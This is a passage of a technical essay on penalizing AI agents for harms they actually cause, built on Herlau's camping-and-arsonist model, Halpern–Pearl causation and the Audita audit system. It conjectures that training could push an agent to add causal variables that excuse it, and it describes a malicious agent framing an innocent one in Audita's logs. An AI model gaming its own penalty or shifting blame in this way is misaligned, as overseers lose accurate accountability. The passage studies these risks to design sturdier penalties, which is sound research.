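Herlau wants the agent to follow a different principle, that it is to blame for the outcomes of events it causes and for no others. This requires a definition of causation that can count Albert's campfire as a cause even though the forest would have burned without it.

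### Herlau's method

The designer writes the causal model by hand. In the camping model, A is 0 if the agent doesn't camp, 1 if it camps safely and 2 if it camps unsafely. P is 1 if the arsonist starts a fire, and F is 1 if the forest burns:

F = 1 if A = 2 or P = 1, and F = 0 otherwise.

Herlau includes a fourth variable, for how easy the campfire is to set up, but the analysis doesn't need it. The designer also specifies how events in the environment set the exogenous variables. Each starts at a default value and can change only once during an episode. If the forest has burned by the end, the algorithm lists all the actual causes of F = 1.

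Herlau cites Halpern and Pearl's 2005 work, but his formulas match their original 2001 definition. Part (b) of the formulas sets the whole contingency at once, while the 2005 definition also tests its subsets. Under both definitions, A = 2 is a cause when A = 2 and P = 1, using the contingency P = 0. The definitions differ in other cases, and an agent trained with Herlau's formulas could be penalized for a death after loading a gun that nobody fired.

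Under Halpern's modified definition, which Herlau mentions as an alternative, A = 2 is not a cause by itself when P = 1. The cause is the conjunction A = 2 ∧ P = 1, so the designer has to decide how much to blame the agent for two events when it controls only one of them. This difference matters for the penalty, although Herlau writes that the differences between definitions are "minute" in practice.

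Each cause then gets a blame weight from 0 to 1, which measures how much sooner the agent made it happen:

B = 1 − T / T⁺.

T is the estimated number of steps until the event, given the agent's latest action. T⁺ is the longest delay the agent could have achieved. At each step, the algorithm sets T⁺ to the previous T⁺ minus 1 or to the longest delay now available, whichever is larger. An agent that does something dangerous and then behaves perfectly is therefore still to blame if the event happens. But if the agent returns to a state where the event is again far off, the blame disappears. Herlau's example is a habitually reckless driver who has an accident on a day when he is driving safely.

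Herlau uses expected times rather than probabilities, which would mislead the algorithm. An agent that burns down the forest straight away ends the episode before the arsonist acts, so unsafe camping would seem to prevent arson. The agent learns the expected times from experience, with running averages like those ordinary reinforcement learning uses for rewards.

The final penalty is the value assigned to the harm multiplied by the largest blame weight among its causes. For the forest, this is −100 × B. If the agent could have delayed the arsonist and didn't, P = 1 would have a positive weight too, so the method can also blame an agent for failing to prevent harm.

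### The camping experiment

Herlau compared this method with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action in each state. At each step, the arsonist had a 10% chance of starting a fire. The agent's action took effect with probability p_A. (Herlau's text describes p_A as the chance that an action has no effect, but the results make sense only the other way round.) Herlau trained each method 50 times and tested each trained agent on 100 episodes.

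| | p_A = 1 | p_A = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, Q-learning | −80.0 | −82.3 |
| Average return, causal penalty | −90.0 | −90.6 |
| Blame weight of the unsafe campfire | 0.989 | 0.741 |
| Blame weight of the arsonist's fire | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The returns include the full −100 for the burnt forest, so −90 means the agent camped safely and −80 means it camped unsafely. With the causal penalty, the agent learned to give up 10 points to avoid burning a forest that was going to burn anyway. It did so because, when p_A = 1, the blame weights make unsafe camping worth about 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 in training and safe camping worth about 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. Unsafe camping would be the better choice only if its blame weight were below about 0.1.

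The experiment shows that an agent can learn which events it controls when the designer has already supplied a suitable causal model, but it doesn't test the choice of variables. It also rarely tests the harder case in the story that motivated the method, where the arsonist starts a fire too and A = 2 is a cause only because we can suppose that he doesn't. In the experiment, an unsafe campfire usually ends the episode before the arsonist acts, so P still has its default value of 0. A = 2 is then a but-for cause of the fire, and no conservative extension can change that verdict.

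### Adding variables to the camping model

The calculations below illustrate what could happen in that story and are not part of Herlau's experiment. Let the blame weight be 1 for the agent's campfire and 0 for anything the arsonist does. In Herlau's model, unsafe camping scores 20 − 100 = −80 and safe camping scores 10, so the best policy is to camp safely.

Now suppose that the arsonist's fire sweeps through the forest before the campfire can spread. Let PB = 1 mean that the arsonist's fire burns the forest, and AB = 1 that the agent's campfire burns it while it is still standing:

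PB = P, AB = (A = 2) ∧ ¬PB, F = PB ∨ AB.

This is the five-variable rock model with the arsonist in Suzy's role and the agent in Billy's. The forest still burns exactly when A = 2 or P = 1, so the extension is conservative. But AB's actual value is 0, and the agent can affect the forest only through AB, so A = 2 is no longer a cause under any of the three definitions. Unsafe camping scores 20 and is now the best policy.

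If the campfire burns the forest first, the equations are

AB = (A = 2), PB = P ∧ ¬AB, F = AB ∨ PB.

Now A = 2 is a cause and P = 1 is not, so unsafe camping scores −80 again. A designer could also start with a smaller model that leaves the arsonist in the context. Nothing the agent does in that model affects the forest, so unsafe camping carries no penalty.

| Endogenous variables | Is A = 2 a cause of the fire? (original definition) | Unsafe camping | Safe camping | Best policy |
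|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, F | No | 20 | 10 | Unsafe |
| A, P, F | Yes | −80 | 10 | Safe |
| A, P, F, PB, AB, arsonist's fire first | No | 20 | 10 | Unsafe |
| A, P, F, PB, AB, campfire first | Yes | −80 | 10 | Safe |

The second model is a conservative extension of the first, and the last two are conservative extensions of the second. All four give the same prediction about whether the forest burns for any choice of site and any behaviour by the arsonist. A designer who tested only those predictions would find no reason to prefer one model, yet the agent learns to camp safely under two of them and unsafely under the other two.

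The last two models describe different facts, and someone who watched the fires could tell which model was right. If the arsonist's fire came first, most people would agree that the campfire didn't burn down the forest. But the agent chose the campfire's site before either fire spread, and its choice was just as reckless in both cases. Under a penalty for actual causation, a reckless agent therefore goes unpunished whenever something else does the damage first.

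An agent can learn to rely on this even when the order of the fires is uncertain. If the arsonist's fire comes first with probability q, unsafe camping scores 20q − 80(1 − q) = 100q − 80 on average. This is more than 10 when q is above 0.9.

### Two degrees of responsibility

Since the trouble comes from a verdict that jumps between yes and no, a designer might try a graded penalty. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the standard way of grading causes. If X = x is not a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is

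1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of variables in the contingency that must change from their actual values before φ depends on X = x. They use the original definition. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner has degree 1, because the result already depends on it. In an election won 11–0, five other votes must change first, so each vote has degree 1/6.

A second form appears in work by Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, which explains forecasts of how a business process will turn out. They use the modified definition and set the degree of responsibility of a variable X to

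1/(|**X**| + |**W**|).

Here **X** is a cause that includes the variable, **W** is the set of variables held at their actual values, and we choose the pair with the smallest total size. If no cause includes the variable, its degree is 0. Yaacov and colleagues credit this definition to Chockler and Halpern, but the first form counts only variables whose values change, while this one counts every variable in the cause and every variable that the modeller holds fixed.

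The two forms give Suzy the same value until the modeller adds BH. In the three-variable rock model, the bottle depends on her throw once we change Billy's, so the first form gives 1/2. The second form also gives 1/2, because the cause is the pair of throws and nothing is held fixed. With BH added, no variable outside the candidate cause has to change, so the first form gives 1. The second form still gives 1/2, because it counts both her throw and BH, which the modeller holds at 0.

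Chockler and Halpern note that the contingency in the larger model is somewhat unreasonable, since it requires Billy's accurate throw to miss. If the modeller disallows that contingency, Suzy's degree of responsibility under the first form returns to 1/2. Their introduction gives her 1/2 and Billy 0, which fits the larger model only with this restriction. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) keeps the formula 1/(k + 1) but defines k as the size of the whole contingency, so Suzy's degree is 1/2 with or without BH.

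The difference is more extreme with the hospital's generators. The mains supply has degree 0 until the model includes all n backups. Its degree then depends on whether the backups are already running or on standby.

| Event | Model | First form, original definition | Second form, modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Without BH | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Suzy's throw | With BH | 1 | 1/2 |
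| Billy's throw | Without BH | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Billy's throw | With BH | 0 | 0 |
| Mains supply | At least one backup omitted | 0 | 0 |
| Mains supply | All n backups included, already running | 1/(n + 1) | 1/(n + 1) |
| Mains supply | All n backups included, on standby | 1 | 1/(n + 1) |

If the generators are running, both forms count all n. If they are on standby, the first form counts none, because none has to change, while the second counts each one the modeller holds fixed at off.

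### Why a graded penalty doesn't solve the problem

Under the first form, an event has degree 1 exactly when it is a cause by itself under the modified definition, so a degree of 1 stays at 1 in every conservative extension. Any degree strictly between 0 and 1 can fall to 0 when the modeller adds variables, as Billy's does.

Suppose the designer multiplies the −100 penalty for the forest by the degree of responsibility. In the model with A, P and F, unsafe camping has degree 1/2 and scores 20 − 50 = −30, so the agent camps safely. After the designer adds the variable AB for a campfire that arrives too late, the degree is 0 and unsafe camping scores 20, so the agent switches to camping unsafely, just as it did without grading.

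With a graded penalty, an added variable can change the agent's policy even when the yes-or-no verdict stays the same. Suppose that ten arsonists each start a fire large enough to burn the forest, and that the model has a variable for each of them. Under both forms, unsafe camping has degree 1/11. It scores 20 − 100/11, or about 10.9, which is slightly better than safe camping. If we then add a variable for whether any arsonist has started a fire, and make F depend on this variable and A, it takes only one change to make the fire depend on the campfire. The degree of unsafe camping rises to 1/2 and its score falls to −30, which is worse than safe camping. Under the original definition, the campfire is a cause in both models, so an ungraded penalty would have taught the agent to camp safely in both.

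*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies such degrees to groups of agents that act on incomplete information. It points out that Chockler and Halpern's degree ignores how many contingencies a cause has, and proposes a new family of definitions. Any measure that counts variables or contingencies will still depend partly on which variables the modeller includes.

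Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given its beliefs before acting. In their example, Suzy considers four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, both rocks will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8. If the modeller disallows the contingency where Billy's accurate throw misses, her degree of blame is 1/2.

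Averaging in this way makes sense when the agent is unsure what will happen, for example which fire will come first. It doesn't help the agent choose between a model with AB and one without it. When the arsonist's fire comes first, both models can be correct about everything they describe. They aren't rival hypotheses, so the agent could not use evidence to divide its probability between them.

### Who supplies the variables?

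Herlau assumes that the designer provides the model's structure and says how the environment sets its exogenous variables. The agent then can't change the model, but it can learn to exploit whatever the designer left out. This approach is most natural where engineers already have a list of variables, as in the case studies in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025). The paper's algorithms look for the causes of safety violations in two standard control problems, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, and in a simulated F-16 autopilot.

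The designer's choice of variables also determines whose actions can count as causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) gives the example of a doctor who forgets to treat Billy, who stays ill. Any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could have treated him. If the model has a variable only for Billy's doctor, only that doctor's omission is a cause. If it has a variable for every doctor, each omission is a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1. Someone training a hundred agents, any one of which could have prevented an accident, would face the same choice.

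Writing a causal model by hand is impractical for most environments, so a designer might ask another AI system to identify the causes. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, do something similar to help agents learn from delayed rewards. They give a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a record of what happened and ask it which earlier events explain a later outcome. They then move the reward back to those events. In one version of the prompt, inspired by Halpern and Pearl, they ask whether the outcome would have been less expected without an event, and tell the model to omit redundant events on the same path.

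The method assigned credit well. In Crafter, a survival game, agents trained with it earned about twice as much reward as agents trained with a rival method when episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. But the language model doesn't produce variables and equations, so nobody can check whether its choices would stay the same if the same events were described in more detail.

Corcoll and colleagues redistribute rewards so that they always add up to the original amount. A poor explanation may slow learning, but it doesn't change an episode's total reward before discounting. With Herlau's penalty, a poor explanation can change the total, because excusing the agent removes the penalty altogether. This is unavoidable, since the purpose is to stop penalizing the agent for fires that the arsonist caused.

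An agent that can plan in unfamiliar situations may have its own model of the world. A designer who wanted to use this model would need to know what it implies about harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much of this an observer can infer from what the agent does. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watches the agent.

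Even then, the observer can't work out the whole model. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and two internal models fit all the observations equally well. If a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, the first model implies that treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20%, while the second implies 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will prefer.

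They define the *counterfactual harm gap* of a decision as the probability, by the agent's own model, that things will turn out badly but would have turned out well under a baseline decision. Let p be the probability of a good outcome under the decision and p₀ the probability under the baseline. The observer can estimate both, and the harm gap Ω must satisfy

max(0, p₀ − p) ≤ Ω ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p).

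(The theorem as printed has p in place of 1 − p, which doesn't match the quantity in its proof.) Suppose a treatment and the baseline each leave half the patients well. The agent behaves the same way under either of two beliefs. It may believe that the same patients recover either way, so the treatment harms nobody. Or it may believe that the patients who recover with the treatment are exactly those who would not have recovered under the baseline, so the treatment harms the other half.

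An appendix also defines the *causal harm gap* as the probability that the other decision would have caused harm, among cases where the agent took the baseline decision and no harm occurred. If there are only these two options, and harm has probability r under the other decision and r₀ under the baseline, the steps of its proof imply that the gap lies between (r − r₀)/(1 − r₀) and r/(1 − r₀), within the limits of 0 and 1. When r and r₀ are both 1/2, the gap can be anything from 0 to 1, so we can learn nothing about it from the agent's behaviour.

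Neither gap tests for actual causation in Halpern and Pearl's sense, because neither involves contingencies. In the camping story, the forest burns whatever the agent does, so the counterfactual harm gap of unsafe camping is 0. The causal harm gap is undefined, because there are no cases where the agent camps safely and the forest survives.

Bellot and colleagues also assume the agent's model has the same variables as the observer's. Without this assumption, the observer knows even less. By Lemma 4.3, an agent whose model includes AB makes the same predictions about A, P and F as one whose model omits it. If the two agents' rewards depend only on those three variables, the agents have no reason to behave differently. If their rewards depend on their own causal verdicts, an agent that camps unsafely reveals that it doesn't count itself as a cause. But the observer can't tell whether that agent's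 model includes AB or leaves the arsonist in the context.

### Would training favour variables that excuse the agent?

If the agent's own model determines the penalty and training can adjust that model to increase reward, training might favour adding variables that stop the agent's action from counting as a cause of the harm. In the camping example, adding AB raises the reward for unsafe camping by 100 without changing what the agent does or what happens to the forest.

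Training the model to make accurate predictions might not prevent this, because a model scored only on A, P and F would score equally well with or without AB. A false version of AB would lower the score only if the training data showed which fire came first, or if someone intervened on one of the fires.

This is still a conjecture. The theorems show that variables which excuse the agent exist whenever it is not a cause under the modified definition, and the arithmetic shows that they can change the best policy, but neither shows that training would find them. Herlau's agent couldn't have found them, because its causal model was fixed and training adjusted only its estimates of rewards and times. Corcoll and colleagues prompted a separate language model and didn't train it on the agent's rewards. To test the conjecture, a researcher would have to train the causal model and the policy together,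 and check whether variables like AB appear more often when they reduce the penalty than when they don't affect it.

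## Penalties and audits that withstand added variables

If adding variables to the causal model can excuse an agent, a designer can define the penalty without using actual causation. Side-effect penalties do this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

### Comparing outcomes with a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build such a penalty from a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the agent's state s deviates from it. The agent's usual reward falls by β · d(s; s′), where β sets the weight of side effects. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of options:

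d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x in the set S, and R(s; x) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from s to x. The penalty is therefore larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

A penalty penalizes the agent for other people's actions if its baseline is the state in which the agent started, which is the obvious choice. In one of their toy environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent learns to take the dish off the belt. In the camping task, a penalty with this baseline would penalize the agent for the arsonist's fire wherever the agent camped.

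Comparing with an agent that does nothing from the start avoids that problem, but it can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In one example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to match the baseline, in which the vase breaks. The stepwise inaction baseline compares with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so the agent is penalized for each effect once. To catch delayed effects, the designer also simulates what follows if the agent does nothing from then on. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline.

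A penalty of this kind is stable if it is a fixed function of the old variables' values under two interventions, one setting the agent's action to what it actually did and the other setting it to the default. By Lemma 4.3, the old variables have the same values under each intervention in every conservative extension as in the original model, so the added variables cannot change the penalty.

The unsafe camper is not penalized for the fire, because the forest burns either way. With simulated delays, the camper receives a small penalty for burning it early. If the arsonist would have burned the forest n steps later, the penalty is 1 − γⁿ times the full amount, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and n = 10, the penalty is about a tenth of the full amount.

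Relative reachability isn't completely stable either, because it averages over all states, and new variables can change how many there are. Suppose fire can turn an intact forest into a burnt one, and nothing can turn it back. With these two states, burning the forest makes one of them unreachable, so d = 1/2. If the designer also records which of three trails is open while the forest stands, and the agent can switch between them, burning the forest makes three of the four states unreachable, so d = 3/4. If the designer instead records three patterns of ash that the agent can rake into one another, burning the forest makes only one of the four states unreachable, so d = 1/4. The guarantee holds only if the designer keeps the original set of states.

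Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an advanced system might do better by changing how it represents its surroundings, and the designer would then have no say in how finely it divides them. They also note that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is driving on a motorway. The stepwise baseline can remove an agent's incentive to prevent harm from its earlier actions. If an agent leaves a front door open on its way to the shops and the wind will knock over a vase unless the door is closed, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

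One answer to the motorway problem is to hold an agent responsible for the extra risk of its action over a safer alternative, as *CARGO* (2026) does for cooperative driving. This doesn't hold the unsafe camper responsible either.

Another answer is to agree on the default in advance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes an insurance charge for each action, equal to its risk minus the risk of an alternative fixed by contract. The alternative to sending an email, for example, is saving a draft. The operator can't pick a more convenient default after seeing the charge. Only actions that affect designated resources, such as ledgers, databases and permissions, incur a charge, so the contract also determines some of the variables. Chen acknowledges that the charge is not unique and depends on these choices.

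The comparison can also use scores in place of states. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers score each action and add up the differences from a default action's scores:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the i-th overseer's score and a₀ is the default. Adding an overseer can raise an action's penalty but never lower it, so nobody can excuse an action by adding overseers. An added overseer can still change which action ranks first, because it may raise some actions' penalties more than others.

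Side-effect penalties can also make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the harm rate for favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours the agents did from 77.5% to 70.5%. With feedback that traced broken tests to the exact code responsible, the harm rate was 20.7% and the agents did 87% of the favours.

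### Penalizing only single modified causes

A designer who wants to keep basing penalties on actual causation can penalize the agent only when its action is by itself a cause under the modified definition. Such an action remains a cause in every conservative extension, so adding variables can introduce a penalty but never remove one.

An agent then gains nothing by adding variables to the model, but it can gain by leaving them out. For example, if the campfire burns the forest before the arsonist's fire can, unsafe camping is a cause by itself only in a model with a variable for whether the arsonist's fire burned the forest. An accuser can gain by adding a contrived variable, like the sensor that made a key a cause of a machine's running. So the designer should require variables for how the harm came about, and ask for evidence of what happens when someone intervenes on those variables.

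The main drawback is that overdetermined harms go unpunished, since each event is then only part of a cause. Two agents trained with this penalty could burn down the forest without being penalized if they simultaneously started fires that were each large enough to destroy it.

If the designer trains both agents, a joint but-for test closes the gap by checking whether the forest would have survived had both acted safely. The result depends on a formula in the old variables, so no conservative extension can change it. But the test penalizes both agents even if one did nothing wrong. It also doesn't help when an arsonist the designer isn't training set the other fire.

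Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide the penalty among agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses them to assign responsibility, and includes each agent's responsibility in its utility along with its reward. An agent's share is the difference it makes when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. If two agents each set a fire that would suffice alone, the first to join makes all the difference, so each agent's share is 1/2.

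This calculation depends only on the outcome for each combination of actions. A conservative extension therefore does not change the shares, as long as the agents and their default actions stay fixed. In the camping task with one arsonist, the unsafe camper receives half of the 100-point penalty, which is enough to make safe camping the better choice.

However, the shares are the same whichever fire did the damage. The camper pays 50 even if the arsonist's fire had already destroyed the forest. This may be a good way to deter recklessness, but it is a poor account of who burned the forest down. Another problem is that the shares depend on who is on the list. With ten arsonists, the camper's share falls to 1/11, and unsafe camping becomes the better choice again, as it did with a graded penalty.

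### Causes in some extension or in every extension

We can't avoid choosing among a model's conservative extensions by penalizing an agent whenever its action is a cause in at least one of them. The first step of Halpern's alternation theorem shows why.

If the agent camps safely and the arsonist burns the forest, adding a variable like X₁ in that theorem makes camping safely a cause of the fire under the original and updated definitions. The variable prevents the fire only if someone sets it to 0 and the agent stays at home. Adding a sensor like the one for the key gives the same result under the modified definition.

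So the agent is guilty under this rule whatever it does. When the arsonist always burns the forest, the rule has the same effect as the penalty for every bad outcome, and the agent again learns to camp unsafely.

Suppose we instead require the action to be a cause in every conservative extension. The earlier results on removing causes show that, whichever of the three definitions we apply in the extensions, the single events that meet this requirement are exactly the modified definition's single causes in the starting model. So this rule is equivalent to the previous option and has the same gap for overdetermined harms.

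The result also depends on which model we start with. Suzy's throw is a cause in only some extensions of the three-variable rock model, but it is a cause in every extension of the five-variable model.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, simplifies the model instead of enlarging it. On his definition, one event is a cause of another if the second depends on the first in some *structural simplification* of the model. To simplify a model, we delete a link between two variables and let the affected variable take more than one value where the link would have determined it. Each deletion must stop one variable from influencing another by any route and must preserve every but-for dependence that actually holds. Together, the deletions must add as few new but-for dependences as possible.

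In the five-variable rock model, we can delete the link from BH to BS. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and may or may not shatter if it doesn't. Without her throw it might have stayed whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw no longer affects the bottle.

A finite model has only finitely many simplifications, so applying this definition doesn't require imagining new variables. But like any definition that distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's, it can't give the same verdicts in the three-variable and five-variable models.

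### Excluding abnormal contingencies

A normality ordering can prevent the opposite change, in which adding variables turns a non-cause into a cause. Under the updated definition, it always does so for single events if it respects the equations for the new variables, so an agent cleared in the first model stays cleared.

In the camping task, that guarantee can preserve a mistake, as it did with the hospital's mains supply. If the first model leaves the arsonist in the context, the agent stays cleared even after the designer adds variables showing that its campfire destroyed the forest.

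This result requires a normality ordering in which a world without arson is not at least as normal as the actual one. Few people would accept such an ordering, so the disagreement is now about the ordering rather than the variables.

### Fixing the list in advance

A designer can also settle the variables before anything goes wrong. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) does this for teams of AI agents and robots. The system records every message between the agents and uses the record to determine who was responsible for a bad outcome.

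Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect the message should have. A recorder seals the messages so that later changes can be detected. When something goes wrong, Audita traces the citations back from the outcome and builds a causal model with a binary variable for each verified message and a variable for each required message that nobody sent, such as a supervisor's order to halt. The analyst therefore can't invent variables to suit a verdict.

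Audita then applies a production test, which removes any message whose effect never reached the outcome. This test serves much the same purpose as the variable BH in the rock model, but Audita applies it before building the model. A second test looks for causes under the modified definition. It grades each cause **X**, with variables **W** held fixed, by the formula that Yaacov and colleagues use, 1/(|**X**| + |**W**|). An agent's grade is the highest that any of its messages receives. Finally, Audita reruns the events without the supposed cause and reports that cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by a set amount.

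After the production test is applied, all of Du and Chen's test models are monotone, so holding variables fixed never helps and the grade is 1/|**X**|. Du and Chen prove that an agent can't change its grade by splitting one message into several that all have to be present. Removing any one part has the same effect as removing the whole message, so no minimal cause contains two of them. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only one way of adding variables.

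An agent is culpable only if its grade is above 0 and it broke a duty registered in advance. Audita checks whether the agent broke the duty by examining the messages it sent and received.

Du and Chen tested this on language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems together. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. They measured error by adding up the differences between the reported and true grades.

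| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one event at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties but not the correct answers | 0.159 |

The improvement comes from the duties. Without them, the Halpern–Pearl grades did no better than changing one event at a time, and worse than Shapley values. Du and Chen use duties and the same responsibility formula to define the true grades, so the comparison favours a system that uses both. The comparison tests how well Audita applies its standard, but not whether the standard or the list of variables is right.

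They also simulated robot accidents in which they had assigned responsibility in advance, and Audita recovered those assignments exactly. In 300 accidents where nobody was responsible, Audita assigned no responsibility, while the language-model judges always assigned it to someone, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

Exact answers get expensive as incidents grow. The calculation took 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting candidate messages and 62.1 seconds with 14.

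### What a fixed list leaves open

Even when the variables are fixed, a malicious agent can manipulate the equations, because Audita takes some of its causal links from the agents' own citations. The malicious agent can make its harmful command conditional on a particular message from an innocent agent, and cite that message. The message is then a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the attacker always raised the innocent agent's grade to 1, but Audita never found that agent culpable because it had broken no duty.

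Audita's preemption tests also leave out the hardest case. In those tests, something physically stops the first command and a later command does the harm, so removing the later command prevents the harm. But in the rock story, Billy's rock is already in the air. The production test would rule out his throw and leave Suzy's as the only cause. If Audita then reran the events without her throw, Billy's rock would break the bottle, and her throw would fail the final check. When a check fails, Audita refines the model, and here the refinement would need a variable like BH that Audita could hold at 0.

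The list may omit the decisive event, such as arson by someone outside the team, who sends no messages. If Audita reran the camping episode with a safe campsite, the forest would still burn, so Audita would clear the agent of causing the fire. But it would report a breach if the agent had a registered duty to avoid unsafe sites.

When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. Audita never assigned anyone too much responsibility in 1,200 simulated cases, but this may not hold in general. Suppose two commands were each sufficient for the harm and only one was recorded. If the rerun leaves out the unrecorded command, the recorded one looks like the only cause, and its grade rises from 1/2 to 1. If someone deletes a recorded command, Audita detects the gap and reports a range from 1/2 to 1, but it can't detect a command that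 was never recorded, because that leaves no gap.

A finding of culpability also depends on which duties are chosen. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. An organization can at least publish its duties before an incident, so that everyone knows the standard.

A designer could penalize the breach whether or not it caused harm. An agent that loses more than 10 points for choosing an unsafe campsite will camp safely, whatever the arsonist does and whichever variables anyone adds to the model. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for breaking rules that a program can check. Agents trained with only the penalty learned to do nothing useful and failed in every run, so the paper keeps the reward for finishing the task as the main signal.

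It also advises penalizing only what agents do, not what they fail to do. That would leave out many real accidents, since 11 of the 42 public records of robot accidents that Du and Chen collected involved a missing safeguard, such as a failure to lock out a machine. A penalty for causing harm can also cover actions that nobody foresaw, whereas a rule against unsafe campsites works only if someone thought of it beforehand.

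### A check for penalty designers

A designer who still wants to penalize causes can measure how much the verdicts depend on the variables. The check has five steps.

1. Choose a definition and a starting model, and collect cases in which the harm occurred.
2. Before computing any verdicts, list plausible additions. These should include backups left in the context and variables for which event actually produced the harm.
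3. Keep only the additions that are conservative and make believable predictions about what happens under interventions on the new variables.
4. Recompute the verdict with each addition alone and with every combination. As the hospital's generators showed, a verdict may change only when the last one goes in.
5. Report the share of cases in which the verdict changes, the direction of the change and the variables responsible.

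Here is the check for the camping task, with made-up numbers. The starting model has the variables A, P and F, and the added variables AB and PB record whether the campfire or the arsonist's fire burned the forest. The forest burned in all 100 episodes, and the table shows whether the agent's choice of site was a cause by itself.

| What happened | Episodes | Original definition, before → after | Modified definition, before → after |
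|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe site, no arson | 40 | Yes → yes | Yes → yes |
| Unsafe site and arson, campfire spreads first | 20 | Yes → yes | No → yes |
| Unsafe site and arson, arsonist's fire spreads first | 30 | Yes → no | No → no |
| Safe site, arson | 10 | No → no | No → no |

Under the original definition, 30% of the verdicts change, all because of AB, and every change excuses the agent. Under the modified definition, 20% change, all because of PB, and every change makes the agent liable. A designer who used the original definition and tried only PB would therefore have found no changes.

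The theorems give a worst case for the original definition's positive verdicts. Under that definition, the agent's choice is a cause in 90 episodes of the starting model. In 40 of these, the choice is also a cause by itself under the modified definition, so no conservative extension can remove the verdict. For each of the other 50, some conservative extension can, and the plausible additions removed 30 of these 50. A contrived variable could overturn any negative verdict, so the reliability of the check on negative verdicts depends on the list of additions.

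The designer should also check whether the changes affect what the agent learns. Suppose each guilty verdict costs 100 points, and these episodes are typical of what happens when the agent camps. Under the original definition, unsafe camping scores −80 on average before the additions and about −47 after them. Under the modified definition, it scores about −24 before and −47 after. Safe camping scores 10 throughout, so the agent should learn to camp safely in every version. It would learn to camp unsafely only if the penalty applied in fewer than a tenth of the unsafe episodes.
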